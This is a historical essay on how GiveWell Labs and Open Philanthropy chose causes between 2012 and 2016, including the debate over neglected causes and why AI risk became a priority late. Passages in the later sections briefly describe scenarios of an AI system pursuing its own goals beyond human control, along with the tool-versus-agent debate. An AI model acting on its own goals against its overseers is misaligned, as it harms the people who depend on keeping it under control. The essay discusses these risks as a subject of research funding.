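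It later found contractors, but for other jobs. In *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, Karnofsky (2014) named Nick Beckstead, who was doing shallow investigations of catastrophic risks, and David Roodman, who was reviewing research evidence. GiveWell had advised Beckstead on similar work in 2012 and was about to hire him full-time.

Writing up the results was another bottleneck. By March 2015 the staff had completed many investigations without writing them up, so they had examined more causes than the number of published reports suggests.

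### Seven candidates for deeper work

In September 2013, Karnofsky listed seven causes that GiveWell might investigate deeply:

- **Labour mobility**, or making it easier for people to move to richer countries for work. Research suggested enormous benefits, and few groups argued for more immigration on humanitarian grounds. GiveWell was unsure about the possible harms and about how much change was feasible.
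- **Geoengineering research**, which studies ways to alter the climate deliberately. It received very little money compared with other responses to climate change, but GiveWell thought that expanding the field could be dangerous.
- **Criminal justice reform** seemed unusually tractable, with results possible below the federal level within a few years. Several large funders worked on it, but few supported the ideas of Mark Kleiman, a professor who studied crime policy.
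- **Factory farming** affected far more animals than other animal welfare causes and received far less money. Its priority depended on how much weight GiveWell gave to animal suffering.
- **Open science** had little philanthropic money, though more than many of the other candidates. GiveWell was less sure of its importance and thought it would teach them less.
- **Malaria control** was well funded overall but might have gaps, such as research on insecticide resistance. Even the well-funded parts might make very good use of more money.
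- **The history of philanthropy**, together with journalism about it, might help future donors give better, and almost nobody funded it.

GiveWell chose these causes partly because they would be good to learn from. It favoured causes where it had a workable plan and suitable staff, and did not expect the list to match its view of the best causes a year later. This made sense while it was still working out how to investigate a cause. But it makes the list weak evidence of which causes GiveWell thought most valuable, and an important cause could go uninvestigated for a long time if it was hard to study.

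Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell had a reasonably representative view of all seven fields, or soon would. GiveWell had not formally investigated malaria control, and its view of that cause came from evaluating a bednet charity. Open science, the only candidate with a published medium-depth report, appealed to GiveWell less than the four causes listed above it.

### Learning grants

A deep investigation needed a program officer, someone who works full-time on one cause. On 10 October 2013, Karnofsky explained that GiveWell could not spare existing staff and had not found anyone it was ready to hire. In the meantime, it would spend money to learn, perhaps by paying a possible program officer as a consultant, hiring a consulting firm, or funding a group of experts to propose a strategy. It might also make lightly vetted learning grants to small organisations or academics with concrete ideas.

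Karnofsky gave the example of GiveWell and Good Ventures paying for 50 projects in a year at an average of $100,000. The total would be $5 million, a fraction of 1% of what Good Ventures expected to give away over its lifetime. The spending would be worthwhile if it noticeably improved later grants or helped organisations grow enough to use more money. A funder known to be ready to spend would also attract staff and proposals more easily.

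The argument depends on GiveWell having plenty of money and very little staff time. GiveWell had taken six weeks over the Cochrane grant, and at that rate 50 grants made one after another would have taken nearly six years. Lighter vetting saves most of that time, but staff still have to follow up on a grant to learn from it. Karnofsky expected many of the projects to teach GiveWell little, and reserved the right to stop following any that were not worth the time. Staff would therefore have needed to spend time finding out which of the 50 projects deserved attention, and he did not estimate how many hours this would take.

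By October 2014, Good Ventures had made several grants in labour mobility, criminal justice reform and macroeconomic policy, largely to explore what a funder could do in those areas. Learning grants later became an optional part of medium-depth investigations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*.

### Are underfunded causes better?

In a comment on the September post, a reader named Uri Katz objected to GiveWell's preference for causes with few funders. He pointed out that a cause can have a lot of money that is spent badly. Its best organisations might then be overlooked, and they might be the best places to give.

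Berger replied that an outsider can quickly find out how much money goes into a field but not how well people spend it. He added that whether a cause is crowded depends on how one defines the cause. For example, many foundations worked on migration, but few supported the ideas of Michael Clemens, a scholar at the Center for Global Development who saw migration as a way to reduce poverty.

Katz accepted this as a starting point, provided that GiveWell eventually checked whether money did as much good in neglected causes as in crowded ones. Berger said that GiveWell would look for specific overlooked opportunities in any cause it recommended, as it had with bednets in the crowded field of global health. But he conceded that GiveWell would probably miss some good opportunities in crowded causes because it was not well equipped to recognise them.

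That concession barely weakens the rule, since a quick first screen is bound to miss things. Berger's point about definitions weakens it more. If GiveWell can narrow any crowded cause until it finds a part that nobody funds, the rule excludes very little. The choice then depends on whether the neglected part is valuable, and funders who know the field may have had good reasons to leave it alone. GiveWell had spent weeks asking funders for their reasons before the Cochrane grant, but its three questions covered only who was working on a cause, not why others had stayed away.

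In *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, a 2014 post, Karnofsky was less confident that GiveWell could judge this. Labour mobility, for example, looked neglected as a way to reduce poverty but crowded as part of the American fight over immigration. He suggested that a committed new funder might be able to add value in any cause, and that how much was at stake might be easiest to know. This brought him somewhat closer to Katz's view.

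### What became of the candidates

Two of the seven became major programmes. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that Open Philanthropy had hired Chloe Cockburn to lead criminal justice reform and Lewis Bollard to lead farm animal welfare in 2015. Farm animal welfare is still a programme. Criminal justice reform became a separate organisation, Just Impact, in 2021, after more than $130 million in grants. Robinson and Berger (2021) praised the team's work in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* but explained that GiveWell's top global health charities could do more good with the money.

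Labour mobility led only to a small programme of immigration grants. In *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, Karnofsky (2015) wrote that so few people and organisations shared its priorities that he could not see enough valuable work for a full-time employee. The shortage of groups working on the cause had attracted GiveWell in 2013, but it now limited what GiveWell could fund.

The history of philanthropy became a small area of work for Open Philanthropy, which commissioned case studies on it. Geoengineering was still a leading candidate in October 2014, but it did not become a programme of its own, and neither did open science or malaria control.

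In November 2025, Coefficient Giving described three criteria for choosing causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability. In its shallow investigations, it still asks essentially the same three questions as in 2013. But according to its *Strategic Cause Selection*, an explainer that updates the 2012 post, it now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability. It will also work in a crowded field if the problem is important enough. In his essay, Berger instead ranks both importance and neglectedness above tractability.

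Coefficient Giving now puts less trust in early judgements of tractability, because political conditions can change unexpectedly. Its main example is the campaign to allow more housing in American cities, which looked unpromising when Coefficient Giving began funding it in 2015 and has since won major changes in the law. One success shows that a cause can win even if it looks hopeless at first, but a funder would also need to know how many such causes it backed without result.

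## Global catastrophic risks and the delay in looking at AI

GiveWell Labs chose global catastrophic risks as one of its four priority causes in May 2012. By September 2013, only one of its seven candidates for deeper work, geoengineering research, came from that category. AI was not on the list, although Karnofsky had known the arguments about its dangers since 2007. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016.

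### The case for preventing catastrophes

Karnofsky's argument of May 2012 had three premises:

1. Climate change, nuclear weapons and bioterrorism could cause such large disasters that averting them might do as much good per dollar as global health aid.
2. Nobody else has good enough reasons to prevent these disasters. Governments have some, but no natural interest group lobbies for preparation, so they may spend too little or spend it badly.
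3. Few foundations try. Of 82 that GiveWell examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats and none on any other threat outside climate change.

Only the third premise came with data, which counted foundations rather than money. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, later strengthened the second premise by pointing out that much of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account. Even so, the US government alone spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. Berger thought private money could still matter there if it influenced how governments spent theirs.

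The argument was also incomplete, because Karnofsky explained how bad a catastrophe would be but not how likely one was or what a donor could do to prevent it.

Karnofsky did worry that a funder could hardly tell whether a project had worked, which was a large concession for GiveWell, an organisation that had made its name by checking results. If a grant halved a 1% chance of disaster this century, the century would pass safely 99.5% of the time instead of 99%, so the funder would learn almost nothing from the outcome. He thought that even indirect signs of success would be hard to find.

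### Economic progress as a source of risk

Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, came to the subject from a different direction. He believed that economic development and "general human empowerment" would probably do far more good than harm, often in ways nobody expects. This belief lay behind GiveWell's recommendations in general, and he saw global catastrophic risks as the most worrying argument against it, because the same progress might also bring disaster. In this post, published on 23 May 2013, he listed seven threats to the worldwide rise in living standards:

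- wars, terrorism and accidents that become more dangerous as technology becomes more powerful
- a natural pandemic
- climate change
- a failure to keep innovating
- a shortage of some key resource, such as oil, food or water
- an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare
- an oppressive government that gains power over much of the world

He expected progress to reduce the danger from pandemics and natural disasters, and to have mixed effects on most of the other risks. AI appeared once, in the first item, beside nuclear and biological weapons.

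Karnofsky called the odds of human extinction over the next hundred years or so "quite low". Technology could kill everyone only if someone developed weapons far more destructive than any that exist and then used them. Superpowers would be unlikely to use a weapon that could destroy humanity, and rogue groups have rarely got hold of the most powerful weapons. A disease would have to be unusually contagious and deadly, and people in remote places or government refuges would probably survive.

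These are good reasons to doubt that a war would kill everyone. They do not address the scenario that worried people about AI, in which a system pursues its own goals and nobody has to decide to use it as a weapon. Karnofsky knew this scenario well, since he had published a long critique of it a year earlier.

He also argued that any discussion of these risks should count the "upside possibilities", such as the end of poverty or the settlement of space. He could imagine a future at least as good as extinction would be bad, so even if he knew that progress was equally likely to lead to either, he might still prefer it to stagnation. But a funder rarely has to choose between progress and stagnation. It could pay to make progress safer, for example by improving disease surveillance before biotechnology advances further, which is attractive whether or not progress would otherwise be worth the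 risk.

### The argument from the far future

Some of GiveWell's closest outside advisers thought that it should give more weight to the distant future. Nick Beckstead and Carl Shulman both had positions at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Beckstead and Shulman (2013), in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, set out their reasoning that November:

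1. Humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting a very long time, becoming very large or eventually enjoying a very high quality of life.
2. From an impartial point of view, almost all the good that anyone can do therefore comes from influencing the very long run.
3. The long run may depend heavily on how people handle the challenges of the next hundred years or so, especially those from new technology.
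4. A donor with substantial resources could make a small but significant difference to how well people handle them.

On this view, extinction is far worse than a disaster from which humanity recovers. GiveWell's 2014 overview of catastrophic risks quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

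The first step requires civilisation to survive well beyond the next century. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman discussed the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, which assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year. At that rate, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Shulman expected it to last a million years because he thought the annual risk could fall. Technological surprises might run out, violence might keep declining and people might spread through space. These trends are possible, but they give only limited support for expecting a long and safe future.

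Someone who accepts the forecast may still reject the conclusion. Shulman noted that some people don't think it is bad to prevent future people from existing. Economists such as William Nordhaus have also objected that giving future generations so much weight would require unacceptable sacrifices from people alive now. In its 2014 overview, GiveWell did not settle how much weight the far future should get.

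The practical dispute was about when to ask such questions. On 19 August 2013, Karnofsky discussed it by phone with Shulman, Beckstead, Robert Wiblin of the charity Giving What We Can, and Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley. The blogger jefftk (2013) transcribed the call in *Flow Through Effects Conversation*. Christiano argued that people know very little about the long-run effects of reducing poverty or speeding up technology, and that this matters a great deal for choosing causes. One caller suggested that GiveWell stop refining its estimates of how many children bednets save and instead ask how saving them affects a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years.

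Karnofsky agreed that these questions were important but doubted that he could answer them. He chose what to study partly by how much he could learn in an hour. He especially liked to ask how many funders a cause already had, because it was "a very answerable question". He thought calculations about the far future would be mostly guesswork, and he would not drop a promising cause because of them. He preferred to postpone them until GiveWell had chosen its priority causes.

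The callers tested this on factory farming. One argued that better treatment of animals does little to empower the people who will shape the future, so a funder can quickly rule the cause out. Karnofsky accepted that its indirect effects looked smaller, but he thought people who do something useful exceptionally well often produce benefits that nobody predicted, and he wanted to keep investigating the cause. His caution was useful, since farm animal welfare became one of Open Philanthropy's major programmes.

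Karnofsky's doubts about long-run calculations are less convincing for threats of extinction. Nobody can say with confidence how a bednet will affect the world in a thousand years, or even whether the effect will be good. But if the future is worth having, preventing extinction clearly helps, and Beckstead and Shulman singled out such risks for this reason. A funder can accept Karnofsky's doubts in general and still make an exception for extinction.

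The two sides were close in practice. The essay named five causes to investigate first: immigration reform, better forecasting, "philanthropic infrastructure" (groups that help people do good in any field), catastrophic risks and meta-research. GiveWell was already studying or considering most of them. Shulman told Tuna in a comment that Good Ventures was closer to his approach than almost any other foundation, though he thought GiveWell cared somewhat less about the long-term path of civilisation than he and Beckstead did.

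The far-future view made the most difference for AI. Shulman told GiveWell that AI seemed to pose a larger risk of permanent ruin than other threats. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and the effects of a nuclear winter would fade, whereas a dangerous AI system would become more capable over time. A commenter on the November essay cited a survey at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. The median respondent thought AI was more likely than nuclear war or engineered pandemics to cause extinction, but less likely to kill at least a billion people.

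This was evidence that AI was worth looking into, though not strong evidence about the size of the risk. Shulman warned that people who believe in large risks are more likely to write about them. They are probably also more likely to attend conferences on them. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, said he knew of no credible estimate of the total chance of catastrophe. He and two colleagues had studied the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia in detail, and their estimates still ranged over several orders of magnitude. GiveWell based its 2014 overview mainly on its conversations with Shulman and Baum.

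### The critique of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky had already studied one organisation that worked on AI, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It wanted to make sure that any future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, would be "Friendly", with goals that fit human values. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) had written that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

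On 11 May 2012, two days after making catastrophic risks a priority, Karnofsky (2012) posted *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* on LessWrong, a discussion site where the institute had many supporters. He explained why GiveWell still did not recommend the institute and made three main objections.

Karnofsky argued that a "Friendly" AGI would still be very dangerous. Even if the institute built one and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The designers might have described human values wrongly, or the system might have a flawed picture of the world. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, and nobody could test this one first.

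**The institute had neglected a safer design.** Karnofsky distinguished "tools" from "agents". Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user its calculation and lets them decide. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought that most software worked this way and that AGI probably could too. A tool-AGI might even help people work out how to make agents safe.

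**The institute's scenario was too specific.** Narrower AI systems might change the world so much before AGI arrived that existing theories would be useless. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

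Karnofsky also thought the institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements and set itself no clear tests. Supporters often replied that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation because so much was at stake. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone demands money by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly imaginary.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not clearly answered in the institute's writing. He later argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the institute was a good use of donations.

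The objections are not a case against working on AI risk. If the first is right, AGI is extremely dangerous even when handled carefully, which makes the problem more important. The second is a proposal for safety research that somebody could have funded. Karnofsky (2012) distinguished the institute from the cause. He called reducing extinction risks "a relatively high-potential cause" and said it was on GiveWell Labs' agenda. He suggested that donors who cared about it could put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

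### Peter Hurford's question

Nineteen months later, nobody at GiveWell had begun to investigate AI as a cause. On 5 December 2013, a reader named Peter Hurford commented on the September update to ask why. He understood Karnofsky's doubts about MIRI, but thought controlling AI was "an incredibly important issue" even if no excellent organisation worked on it.

Hurford was applying GiveWell's own reasoning. GiveWell now judged causes before charities, so its low opinion of one charity was a poor reason to neglect the whole field.

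Karnofsky answered the next day that GiveWell planned to look into AI "fairly soon". He added that its priorities at this stage depended partly on how easily it expected to learn about a cause.

That rule conflicted with GiveWell's preference for neglected causes. Shallow investigations worked best in fields where others had already done much of the thinking, as scientists had with asteroids. Few researchers studied the dangers of AI, and there was no agreed way to estimate them. These gaps made the subject hard to investigate, but they were also signs that a new funder might be useful.

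GiveWell began a shallow investigation of AI in January 2014, on the schedule Karnofsky had promised. Open Philanthropy published the first report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 19 months later, in August 2015.

### How AI compared with other risks

In March 2014, GiveWell made catastrophic risks part of its top goal for the year. It hoped to choose one to three of them for a serious commitment, with a staff member spending much of their time on each for several years and $5 million to $30 million a year available for grants. It warned that it had a substantial chance of missing this goal.

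In June, Berger compared the candidates.

| Risk | What GiveWell had learned | Prospects for a new funder |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About a 1 in 100,000 chance of a possible global catastrophe in the next century | NASA had already tracked most of the large ones |
| Volcanic eruptions | Less than a 1% chance in the next century of one that causes major crop failures | Nobody could prevent them, and prediction was poor |
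| Geomagnetic storms | Sources disagreed about the damage to power grids | GiveWell wanted better estimates first |
| Nuclear weapons | Potential for extreme harm | Philanthropists already gave tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Biosecurity | Danger from natural pandemics now and perhaps from new biotechnology later | GiveWell knew of only one US foundation active in the field |
| Geoengineering | A possible emergency response to climate change, but also a possible cause of conflict | About $10 million a year of identifiable funding worldwide |
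| AI | Machines might outperform people at most intellectual work within decades | Investigation unfinished and staff divided |

Berger favoured biosecurity, then geoengineering, then possibly AI. He was generally more worried about man-made dangers than natural ones, and explained why with a simple calculation. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4%. The natural risk is therefore probably below 10% per 10,000 years, or about 0.1% per century. Berger acknowledged that survival is imperfect evidence of low risk, because only a species that has survived can look back at its record. The calculation also doesn't apply to new technologies, which have no such record.

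On AI, he was inclined to defer to the majority of researchers, who did not seem to consider powerful autonomous agents a substantial risk. But he had found no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported their lack of concern. He thought a funder might pay for one, even if it concluded that the majority was right. This was a good proposal because it would have tested the majority view at little cost.

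Karnofsky added a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". The similar-sounding argument he had rejected in 2012 relied on a tiny probability, whereas Berger's post put the risk of extreme harm from its leading candidates at perhaps 1% or more over 50 to 100 years. Karnofsky's 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that he had also come to see that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did not rely on tiny probabilities.

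GiveWell paused its AI investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, was planning an AI conference. GiveWell sent two representatives. After the conference, many people with relevant expertise signed an open letter calling for research to make AI beneficial, and Elon Musk committed $10 million to such research. In March 2015, Karnofsky called the cause "highly important and worthy of investment", but biosecurity was still the top priority and he was unsure how much room Musk's commitment left for other funders.

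That August, Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 to support more of the research proposals the institute had received, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). In the 2016 post *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority that year and a larger "bet" than the other focus areas, though it would not necessarily receive more money.

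Musk's gift showed a drawback of waiting for experts to agree. The events that persuaded Karnofsky could persuade other donors at the same time, and in 2015 he worried that AI had stopped being neglected just as he saw the case for it. He later decided that it was still neglected, but funders who look for neglected causes cannot count on a cause staying neglected while they wait.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

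In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the question that had mattered most to him was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons and were not bothering to explain them. The distinction between tools and agents seemed likely to be one of those reasons.

Ease of learning was part of the reason for the delay, as Karnofsky told Hurford, but he had also suspected that the case for AI risk was wrong.

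Karnofsky's view began to change after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks of AI, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss them. The biggest change followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unconvincing. He did not see any AI researcher use his own argument about tools.

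The technology also weakened that argument. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers, so a tool's reasoning might be less clear than he had hoped.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the expertise he had been deferring to. He also became more willing to trust the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, because some of its members had noticed the problem early. He was by then sharing a house with Beckstead, but thought that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

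He admitted that he had been wrong, but distinguished this from having been "mistaken", by which he meant roughly that he could easily have changed his mind sooner. He did not feel he had been mistaken, though he knew of no good way to tell. He had discussed the arguments at length with their defenders, and much of the evidence that changed his mind did not exist in 2012.

That is a fair defence of his doubts about the institute, but a weaker defence of the delay. Before writing the critique, he had asked friends in technical fields about the tool idea, and many of them found it intuitive. Their reaction showed that his argument was plausible, but not that it was the reason AI researchers were unworried. He could have asked some of those researchers directly, and a shallow investigation required only a handful of such conversations.
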